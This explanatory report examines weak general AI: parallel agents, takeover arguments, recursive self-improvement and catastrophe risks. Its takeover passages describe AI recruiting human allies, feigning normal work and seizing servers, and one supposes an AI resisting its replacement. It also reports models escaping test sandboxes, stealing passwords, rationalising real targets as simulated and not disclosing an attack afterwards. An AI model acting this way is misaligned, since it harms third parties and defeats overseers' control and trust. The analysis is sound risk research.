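If 5% of the work has to happen in sequence, 20 copies of an AI finish about 10 times as fast as one, but a million copies finish less than 20 times as fast. Doubling the speed of every copy halves the time for all the work, including that 5%, unless the copies are waiting for something outside the computer.

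### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents working under one researcher produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that took other mathematicians months to check. A computer can check a proof only after someone has rewritten it in a formal language with every step spelled out, even the obvious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led an effort to do this for Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024 and has a five-year grant for it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

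The agents took 11 days. Anthropic reports that they proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems, used 29,500 of them, and wrote 13 million lines of code. They produced about six billion tokens, as much as 120 copies of Opus 5 would write running nonstop for 11 days. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million tokens, that output would cost about $240,000. People contributed almost nothing to the mathematics. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote the one-line statement of the theorem, then only occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement.

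The agents' first attempts failed after some early progress, when they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that his group at Columbia University had built with two colleagues (DAPLab, 2026). Prove2Me keeps a map of all the theorem statements and the dependencies between them. An agent picks an unproved statement, proves it, and leaves the result for the others to use. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents planned one to three weeks for the rest of one large part of the proof, but they finished it that evening.

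This is more than the simple threshold model predicts, since in that model a million copies of a system below the threshold achieve nothing. Here, a large group of agents that had got lost finished the job once someone gave them a better way to divide it. So the threshold for a task can depend on how people organise the copies as well as how capable each one is.

Mediasat reports that in November 2026 a team of 1,000 agents running on Fable 5.2 formalised the proof in 30 hours. That was nearly nine times as fast as the earlier effort, with perhaps ten to forty times as many agents and a newer model. Adding agents still helped a great deal, but speed rose by a smaller factor than the number of agents.

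Few tasks suit large numbers of AI agents as well as formalising Wiles's proof. The proof already existed, it split into thousands of pieces, and the proof checker rejected every mistake immediately. Buzzard says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a lot about what formalisation can now do. Programming has some of the same advantages. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen Claude agents wrote a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that could build the Linux operating system. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and cost $20,000 to produce. But there is no automatic checker for a business strategy or a new scientific theory.

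Copies of one system also tend to make the same mistakes. When the nine Claude researchers in Anthropic's experiment all began with the same instructions, they quickly settled on the same idea and stopped exploring. They kept to different lines of research only when each began with a different direction. Statistics shows how much this can matter. Suppose that n advisers each estimate some quantity, that their errors have variance σ² (a measure of how large the errors tend to be), and that the errors of any two advisers have correlation ρ. If we average the estimates, the variance of the result is

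σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the advisers' errors are independent, the correlation between them, ρ, is 0, and a million advisers together make almost no error. If ρ is 0.5, a million advisers are only as good as two independent ones. Varied instructions or a mix of different models can lower ρ, but a million copies of one researcher are much less useful than a million different researchers.

### Could human-level AI overpower humanity by numbers?

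Many arguments that AI could take over the world assume a superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues without that assumption in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He asks whether AI systems would win a fight against people if they tried, and leaves aside whether they would want to. His argument has five premises.

1. Somebody builds an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer.
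2. Training this system takes so much more computing than running it that the developer can use the same amount to run several hundred million copies for a year each.
3. The copies earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, so that their number grows into the billions.
4. They coordinate with each other against people.
5. They get hold of servers and property that people cannot shut down.

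Several hundred million copies of an AI would be more than a thousand times Google's staff, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky compares this to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet attacking our civilisation over the internet.

The system in the first premise is weak only compared with a superintelligence. Karnofsky supposes that each copy might have the skills of unusually well-paid people, such as scientists and quantitative traders. A system that works like an unskilled beginner would not qualify, and neither would one that is brilliant at mathematics but cannot stay on track in a long project.

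The number in the second premise comes from a report by Cotra on the computing power that such an AI would need. Karnofsky assumed a date of around 2036, and the number is too high for 2026. If each copy uses 10^14 operations a second, the 10^27 operations of a current training run are enough to run about 320,000 copies for a year, roughly the workforce of a very large company. Running 300 million copies for a year would take about 10^30 operations, a thousand times as many. If training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, they would reach that size in about four and a half years, so the number is plausible for the 2030s.

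The third premise requires chips and electricity as well as money. The copies could earn plenty and still have to wait for factories to make the chips and for power stations to power them. Better software could get more work out of existing chips, so the premise also depends on how well AI can improve AI.

Karnofsky assumes the fourth premise for the sake of argument, and most of the conclusion depends on it. A common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single one can overpower the rest. Karnofsky agrees that this answers many stories about one group with a new weapon, but not if the AI systems side with each other, because then only the totals on each side matter. The Fermat project gives some reason to doubt that AI systems could coordinate this way, since its agents worked openly on a shared goal and still could not stay coordinated until people gave them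 a good platform. A secret plan among systems from rival companies would be much harder to coordinate. More capable systems might manage it, but they would no longer be weak.

One objection to the fifth premise is that AI systems have no bodies and we can always switch off the computers. Karnofsky answers that AI systems could recruit human allies with money, promises or threats, and have them rent servers and buy property. They could also pretend to do normal work while using a company's machines for their own purposes. If people had already put them in charge of robots or weapons, they would need less help. He expects some warning signs, but points out that revolutions often turn from quiet to open fighting very quickly once people see a chance of winning. Each of these steps is plausible for a skilled group. But millions of copies would have to behave well for years while they waited,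 and a few early attempts could alert everybody, which is often why human conspiracies fail.

The argument is reasonable if there are hundreds of millions of coordinated systems that work as well as good professionals, but nearly all of its premises fail if there are hundreds of thousands of less reliable systems.

### When AI takes over its own improvement

The copies could also work on AI itself. The reader who compared AI to boiling water in 2021 wrote down a simple equation for this. Let A be how good AI is at AI research, h the progress that people make in a year, and r the extra progress that AI makes in a year for each unit of A:

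yearly progress = h + r × A

While A is small, people make nearly all the progress and the pace hardly changes. When A reaches h/r, AI contributes as much as people do, and the total pace is 2h, twice the pace of people alone. After that, AI makes most of the progress and each improvement speeds up the next.

Christiano expected people alone to double the efficiency of AI methods about once a year. He thought progress would be about twice as fast by the time AI was doing most of the work, so the next doubling would take six months. He expected each later doubling to be shorter than the last, whereas in this equation they would all take six months. How quickly the doublings shorten makes a great difference, as these three cases show.

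| Doublings since the crossover | Months taken if every doubling takes six months | Months taken if each is 20% shorter than the last | Months taken if each is half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 10.8 | 9 |
| 3 | 18 | 14.6 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 20.2 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 60 | 26.8 | 12 |

If AI's efficiency doubles in six months instead of a year, then again in three months, then in six weeks, and so on, there is in theory no limit to what AI could do within a year. Some physical limit would stop this long before then, but AI could first become about a thousand times as efficient.

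Christiano expected a smooth crossover because he thought AI should get better at AI research gradually, as it does at other tasks. Before AI alone could improve itself ten times as fast as people could, it would have been able to do so just as fast as people, and it would have taken over the research then. So when AI takes over the research, progress should be about as fast as it already was under people.

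Yudkowsky did not think the time needed had to fall smoothly, since he expected progress to become very fast above some level of ability. An AI might be unable to improve itself however long it ran, while a slightly better one might need only weeks. There would then be no period when AI worked at human speed. Christiano granted that such models were possible but wanted Yudkowsky to produce one.

### How much AI speeds up AI research now

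In early 2025 the best evidence indicated that AI slowed programmers down. METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers did real tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed it had made them faster. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and those who stayed probably gained the least from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. In February 2026 METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much.

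Surveys give larger estimates but are less trustworthy. In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median answers were that AI had made people three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says is probably an overstatement. The paper also cites a comparison of decisions in AI research, in which Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 Claude models.

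Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate researchers' productivity from their output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day as they had in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but under standard economic assumptions Kwa calculated that each researcher's total output had more than doubled. His calculation assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. The Fermat proof shows why the assumption matters. It is more than five times as long as Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics, and is not yet in a form that could be accepted into Mathlib.

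The most thorough measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. For about 11 weeks, METR's researchers studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff surveys and spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Their main measure, an index that combines many test scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to extracts quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la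 IA* (2026) reports.

METR gave little weight to the most dramatic figure, a report by employees using Anthropic's best internal model that they were about 12 times as productive (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*). An index of test scores is better evidence, but it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had already noticed that acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics for this reason. METR also compared one company with its own past, without a control group, so it could not cleanly separate the effect of AI from other changes, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version, so outsiders cannot check the result. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with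 many of the conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research (post reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. The crossover in the simple equation is at 1, so Anthropic would be close to it and, given the uncertainty, might have passed it. But the crossover is probably further off than this suggests. METR found that AI was speeding up research mainly by helping people rather than by making its own contributions, so much of that 0.7 would disappear without the people.

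The estimates had also risen in steps. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more when it released Opus 5.5 and at 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was 1.9 after it included models that Anthropic had not released. Part of the rise comes from better data, but so far it looks like Christiano's gradual approach to the crossover, not Yudkowsky's sudden drop. The rise was still faster than many people expected. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

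### What could slow the loop

A developer has to divide its computers between serving customers, running copies as researchers, and running the experiments that those researchers propose. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 2026 paper on how countries might verify limits on AI, includes a model of this choice. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the pace of progress is

pace = φ × (x × K)^ε

where K is the developer's total computing power, x is the share that goes to research, and φ stands for how much the current AI helps. The paper sets ε at one half, so four times the research computing only doubles the pace. It also assumes that an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field would make research ten times as fast as one that can merely automate coding, for the same amount of computing. On these assumptions, getting from one to the other takes 18 months at full speed. These values are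 the paper's own choices and not measurements, but they show how an AI could make research much faster and still leave a year or more before its strongest successor.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers also have to work towards vague goals and often wait a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model. In a pilot study the report describes, forecasters gave developers only an 18% chance of fitting six years of recent progress into two years, even in scenarios where AI did better than human researchers on month-long projects.

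*TasteVal* (2026) tests AI's taste, meaning its skill at deciding which experiments to run, and puts the results into an economic model to examine when the loop could keep itself going. In a fully automated laboratory, progress would sustain itself even if better researchers brought only modest gains, for almost any split of the money between experiments and AI researchers. If a third of the research money still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only under the more optimistic assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the money. The tests used small, quick experiments on a single chip, so they may overstate how well AI would do in real research. But the result helps explain how AI can double the pace of research without setting off an explosion, because the remaining human work and the experiments limit further gains.

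MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the same unevenness across science. They calculate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by people, so research should speed up greatly once the two are about equal. They expect the biggest gains in mathematics, computer science and other fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, and smaller ones in fields like drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

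### How long would the weak stage last?

Byrnes thinks these limits apply only to the present kind of AI. He argues that language models become useful early because they learn to imitate what people have written, whereas a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself from the start. By the time such a system could do anything impressive, it would already have the ability that matters most, and he estimates that reaching superintelligence would then take at most 30 more person-years of research.

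Copying makes this guess more worrying. Three hundred researchers could do 30 person-years of work in about five weeks. A thousand copies of the new system, each as good as a researcher and working day and night, could do it in about 60 hours if they could divide the work. The limits on experiments would apply here too, since adding researchers doesn't make a training run finish sooner. Byrnes would have to reply that the experiments need little computing power and finish quickly, as they would if a single graphics card were enough for training. If he is wrong, the work could still take years, even with a thousand copies.

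Under either kind of AI, the main effect of the first general system may be to help build the next one. A weaker system can evidently do useful work on a stronger one. In one experiment, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 correct the behaviour of an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the best came close to the results of Anthropic's normal training with about one fifteen-thousandth as much data.

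Suppose the first system is worth 1 unit a year in ordinary use and its successor is worth 100 units a year. If the first system helps researchers finish the successor six months early, it adds 50 units, far more than its ordinary use does. If the successor is dangerous, the same calculation applies to harm. A faster pace also shortens the weak stage, which leaves people less time to learn from it. At twice the old pace, a two-year weak stage would last one year.

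## Could a weak general AI cause or prevent a catastrophe?

Even a short period of weak general AI might be long enough for a disaster. Karnofsky's argument from numbers assumes hundreds of millions of skilled copies working together against people, but some ways of killing very many people might require much less. Others hope that the first general AI systems, while still too weak to be dangerous, could help prevent a catastrophe with later ones. Both ideas depend on how capable a system must be to cause a catastrophe or to help prevent one.

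### How much ability would it take?

In the LessWrong post *Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, yrimon argued that people worry about superintelligence and neglect what comes before it. Yudkowsky had defined a "powerful" AGI as one that could invent and deploy biotechnology at least ten years ahead of what people can do. yrimon thought something much weaker might kill us first, "like the type that can bribe folks into starting a nuclear armageddon".

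yrimon rates systems on two scales. One is purposefulness. A chatbot that pursues whatever goal its user gives it has a local purpose. It has a global purpose if its copies, in different conversations with different people, all work towards the same end. yrimon expects training to produce global purposes eventually, because copies that undo each other's work are less useful. Shared memory and long tasks would make this more likely. But developers don't train for it directly, so yrimon sees no particular reason to expect it soon.

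The other scale, intelligence, has two milestones. The first is being able to break the developers' rules without anyone noticing, and the second is being able to build a better version of itself that keeps its goals. yrimon thinks that a system with a goal of its own that has passed both milestones would secretly improve itself until it could take over the world. A system that has passed only the first would have as much to fear from a stronger AI as we do. It might try something desperate to stop its replacement, such as urging all its users to lobby politicians against the next model.

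These steps don't quite support the title. A system that improves itself into a superintelligence and then takes over is no longer weak by the time it kills anyone. A weak system could carry out only the desperate gamble or the war, and yrimon mentions the war in only a single clause. A commenter added that humanity already has a gun pointed at its head, and that tricking a Russian missile crew into firing would probably not be hard.

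In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. A system with no intelligence can therefore cause a nuclear alarm, but missile crews need coded orders from above before they launch, more than one person has to act on those orders, and other evidence may contradict a fake. To start a war this way, an AI would have to deceive several suspicious people at the same time. That is much harder than making a convincing forgery, though nobody has shown that it would take a superintelligence.

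Numbers might make up for a lack of skill. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of working, the chance of at least one success is about 10% over a thousand attempts and about 63% over 10,000. This assumes that the odds stay the same, but the first plot to be discovered would make people more suspicious, and they would probably shut the system down.

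It is also unclear why a weak AI would want a war. Someone else in the thread pointed out that an AI would have no reason to wipe out humanity before robots could keep the power stations and factories running. A system facing replacement might care less about this, but another commenter doubted that a system would resist its successors. An assistant that only pursues the goals people give it could help build a better AI without asking whether that AI shared its goals. So far this commenter looks right. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, spent 60 hours correcting the behaviour of a stronger model.

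### When it is already too late

Weak systems could also cause a catastrophe that happens much later, when AI is strong. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that the day AI takes control matters less than the "point of no return", when people who want to reduce the risk can no longer do much about it. He thought this point might come years before world output starts doubling every four years, and years before anyone uses a superhuman AI.

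He gave three examples, the last two of which don't require general AI. In the first, a developer has a superhuman AI that it has not released and doesn't know how to make safe, and others are about to build and release their own before anyone can convince them of the danger. In the second, weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that politicians will not slow their development. In the third, AI is good at very little except persuasion, but it has made people so divided that no government will take the risk seriously.

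When a system moves the world past such a point, its effect appears only as a change in the chance of a later disaster, not in that year's deaths or output. The simple model of impact in this report's earlier sections leaves out this effect, and so would anyone who judged the system by the damage it had done so far.

A reader compared the point of no return to trying to catch a falling ball in a net, where the moment it becomes too late depends on how strong the net is. Kokotajlo agreed that a point of no return depends on what particular people can do, since a government can still act when a researcher no longer can. His second example also depends on politics, which can change back. Voters who like cheap AI services one year may want strict limits after an accident the next. So the point of no return is useful mainly as a reminder to count slow effects, and nobody can use it to date a takeover.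 Kokotajlo has also added a note to *The date of AI Takeover* that separates points of no return caused by AI from those that a nuclear war or a pandemic might cause.

### Misuse and loss of control

In misuse, a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. In a loss of control, an AI does harm that none of the people responsible for it wanted. Misuse requires a less capable AI because the person supplies much of what the AI lacks. A criminal already has a goal, can pursue it for months, can spend money and can do physical work, so the AI needs to provide only the rest. An AI acting alone has to do everything itself, and if people would object, it has to avoid their notice.

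Misuse can become dangerous while AI is still fairly weak. Suppose people's skill at some harmful task follows a bell curve, and the task requires skill at least four standard deviations above average. About one person in 32,000 can do it. If AI raises everyone's skill by one standard deviation, anyone who started at least three above average can do it, or about one person in 740. That is about 43 times as many people, even though the AI can't do the task alone and an average person using it still fails.

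This is only an illustration. Most of the new people would have no wish to hurt anyone, and AI may help beginners more than experts or the other way round. A lack of materials or money and the fear of prison also stop people, and AI does little to change that. But the example shows why an AI's own ability is a poor guide to the harm people could do with it.

### What AI adds to an attack

Evaluators have seen the largest gains in cyberattacks. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that at first only trusted testers would get its most powerful abilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In the 2025 version of its safety rules, OpenAI reserved that label for systems that could find and use unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without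 human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned of AI-powered attacks on important systems. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, in a statement quoted by NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and other signatories of a letter predicted more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the months ahead. They also thought that AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that had built up for years, and called this period the "defenders' window" (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026)). The companies sell these models, so they had an interest in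 saying that AI helps defenders. Their prediction of more attacks was not good for business, which makes it more credible.

The evidence about biological weapons is older and more mixed. In January 2024 OpenAI had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answer questions about making a biological threat. Half could use both GPT-4 and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. The answers from the GPT-4 group were slightly more accurate and complete, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Models had improved a lot by 2025. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help someone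 with basic technical training make such a weapon.

A test of knowledge doesn't show what a beginner can do in a laboratory, though. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted tasks similar to those in virus research. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the trial was too small to measure this well. The best models of December 2026 are much stronger than those used in the trial, so we can't infer from its results how much AI would help a beginner today.

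### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they existed long before an AI could find them. The companies named no algorithms and published no methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newest US standards, which use different mathematics. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

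The companies told the US government first, and on 2 December it called for a faster move to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems over several years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Nobody has reported any harm from these weaknesses, but the new standards don't protect messages that were intercepted earlier. If one of the weaknesses affects encryption, anyone who stored such messages years ago might one day be able to read them.

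Most effects of AI grow with the number of copies and users, but a mathematical discovery is made once and then applies to everyone who relies on the same algorithm. A system far weaker than its successors could therefore have a worldwide effect with a single result. There was some warning of the discoveries. In July, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos Preview helped its researchers weaken HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that nobody had put into use, and find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected a working system. The work on HAWK took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The announcement about cryptography that people do use came a little over four months after that report.

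Such a discovery can cause or prevent harm, depending on who makes it first. Here the finders reported it so that engineers could replace the weak parts before criminals or hostile governments learned how to attack them. The companies also admitted that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research. A developer in another country might find the same weaknesses and not report them.

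### Real break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of a sealed test environment and had entered the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own tests and found three more incidents. It had connected some tests to the internet while believing they were sealed. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were asked to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information, and were told, incorrectly, that they were in a simulation without internet access. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed.

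| Model | What it did | What happened when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version (January 2026) | Broke into one organisation's machine, took passwords and viewed one person's private information | It treated the machine as part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four tests, broke into one company, took passwords and reached several hundred rows of its data | It noted that the company was real and carried on |
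| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's passwords to get further into its systems | It reasoned its way back to the belief that it was in a simulation |
| An unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

These are crimes by ordinary standards, though the damage was small. The attackers stole passwords and read private data. In the January case the model also changed system settings, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. Nobody died, and Anthropic did not report that any company had to stop work. In the first three cases the models used simple techniques against weak defences, and the two companies that Anthropic had reached by the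 end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

The incidents are a useful test of the three conditions that yrimon called necessary for a dangerous AGI. The models had a goal only in the local sense that they were trying to finish the exercise. Anthropic saw no sign that any of them had a goal of its own, and Axios came to a similar view of the OpenAI incident in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models got away with what they did for a while without trying to hide, and none of them tried to build a successor. A narrow task, a wrong belief and an open connection were enough to cause the incidents, so AI systems can do harm that nobody wanted without meeting yrimon's conditions.

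In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure to align its models. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed the company's security, but also faulted the models for motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later view fits the facts better. Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number so that it could open an account. Anthropic conceded that a human tester who went that far would probably have realised that the exercise had become real. Opus 4.7 did realise it, but in two of its four tests it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

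In the January case the model had more of an excuse. It accidentally broke its intended target, which made the task impossible. It then tried to quit eight times but had no way to. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it never said that it had probably attacked an unrelated organisation.

Serious incidents were rare. The first search found break-ins in six of about 141,000 tests. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million records of its models' work, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). The first search missed cases, and the second could have too, because it relied on Claude to judge Claude.

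The rate was much higher when Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access during a test between 25 and 28 July. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which counts 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 122 attempts. All of them failed, and the institute knew of no harm to anyone. But its *Incident Report* describes the behaviour as sustained action against real people and organisations. The difference between the two rates shows that harm stayed rare mainly because restrictions on the models were mostly in place, and less because of the models' own restraint.

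### Would it win a war?

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies war, argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that early general AI would not be a decisive weapon. It could help an army make better and faster decisions, but Weisiger argues that neither would bring an easy victory over a strong opponent.

Better decisions help less than people expect because the enemy also adapts. Armies make themselves unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would lose a good deal of the time. Germany famously outwitted its enemies when it conquered France in 1940, but the plan was a gamble. If the French and British commanders had understood it sooner, they could have cut off the attacking army. An AI might find the best gamble and still lose. Weisiger also expects early military AI to have blind spots that enemies would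 look for, which is a problem especially for weak first versions.

Speed also gives only a limited advantage in war. In Ukraine, both sides have answered each new type of drone with jamming or nets, and any weapon that gives one side an advantage becomes the other side's main target. An army that relied on AI would have to keep replacing its machines, so how fast its factories could build them would limit what it could do. No AI would protect a country from nuclear retaliation, because nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and a single successful launch could do unbearable damage. Winning on the battlefield might not be enough either, since the United States had enough firepower in Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to impose its preferred governments there.

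Weisiger thought cyberwar was the most plausible area for AI to do much better than people, but he doubted that it could leave an enemy defenceless. Governments keep their most critical computers disconnected from any network, and Russia has not managed to disable Ukraine with cyberattacks. A year later, this part of the argument looks weakest, because the flaws in cryptography showed that AI can undermine a defence that whole countries share. Even so, a government that could read its rival's messages would have a great intelligence advantage but would still face its rival's missiles.

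If Weisiger is right about a perfect strategist, the conclusion holds even more strongly for a weak one. But the conclusion is about one country defeating another, so it does not cover a terrorist, who wants to kill people and does not need victory, or an AI that nobody controls.

Weak AI could also make war more likely if people overestimate it. Weisiger warns that AI would destabilise world politics if leaders believed exaggerated claims about it. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation similarly argued in 2018 that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what an enemy believes it can do as on what it can do. A government that feared its rival's AI could find all its missiles might decide to use them first, even if the AI could not find them. This seems a more likely route from weak AI to nuclear war than a machine that bribes or tricks a missile crew, since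 it requires only that governments misjudge a technology that experts also disagree about.

### Is there a pivotal weak act?

Many people who accept that strong AI could cause a catastrophe hope to use weaker AI to prevent one. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that this can't work. He guesses that two years after the first developer can build an AGI that could destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the first developer is careful and the others aren't, its care only delays the catastrophe. He concludes that somebody must use the first AGI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He calls this a "pivotal act".

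His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. He uses it to show roughly how much power such an act would take, though he thinks it's a mild overestimate and doesn't recommend actually doing it.

A pivotal weak act would stop all later dangerous AI systems, and an AI could perform it while still too weak to be dangerous itself. Yudkowsky calls a system "passively safe" if its weakness alone makes it safe, whatever its goals are. A pivotal weak act exists only if the least ability needed to perform it is no greater than the greatest ability at which a system is still passively safe.

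Yudkowsky thinks p is greater. He argues that people can't stop everyone from building AGI without an AI's help, or they would already have done it, so the AI must do something that people could not work out how to do. An AI that can't do this is safe but useless, while one that can is strong enough to kill everybody, and its safety depends on its makers having got its goals right at the first serious attempt. He compares such a system to a nuclear reactor, which avoids melting down only because engineers designed it to and keep it that way.

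Yudkowsky also rejects two ways around this problem. He argues that developers can't train a system to be brilliant at one safe task and helpless at everything else, because useful abilities spread. For example, nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. He also argues that developers can't let a system practise safely millions of times and then use what it has learned, because people would notice the first attempt at something like burning all the world's chips.

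The weakest step is the claim that people would already have done it if they could. Governments could restrict advanced chips without any superhuman help, because a few companies make them and a few countries control those companies. But governments haven't agreed that they should, and an AI doesn't need to be able to build new kinds of weapon to change their minds. If clear evidence of danger were enough to persuade them, p might be quite low. Yudkowsky would reply that governments often fail to act on clear evidence, as the atomic bomb showed.

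The other open question is how large s is. A reader of his argument imagined an AI in a sealed computer, with the ability of ten Terence Taos (Tao is one of the most gifted living mathematicians), working for 20 years on a textbook about making AI safe while human experts checked every page. Such a system might be able to solve the problem but unable to slip a deliberate error past the experts. This assumes that checking is much easier than inventing, which the Fermat project showed is true for formal proofs. But nobody has anything like a proof checker for arguments about how a future AI will behave.

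Yudkowsky's practical advice follows from the dilemma. In *Minimality principle* (2017), he wrote that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that would stop the next ones from destroying the world. He meant the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, which may not be the one that looks mildest. For example, he worries about a system that searches every field of knowledge for ways to reach a goal. He would prefer one that normally searches a single field and needs permission to go further, with people checking the results when it does. The principle implies that developers should make p as small as they can, but *AGI Ruin* argues that it will still be too large.

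### Many small contributions

Christiano answered in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He shared much of the pessimism. He thought that AI might well seize control in an abrupt coup, possibly without clear warning, and that AI would probably take years, but might take only months, to go from having large effects to making the world unrecognisable. But he thought the idea of a pivotal act was a mistake, because no single act has to be decisive. He argued that AI that does what people want can help with safety research, show people convincingly how dangerous other AI could be, and use up opportunities that an uncontrolled AI could otherwise use to grow.

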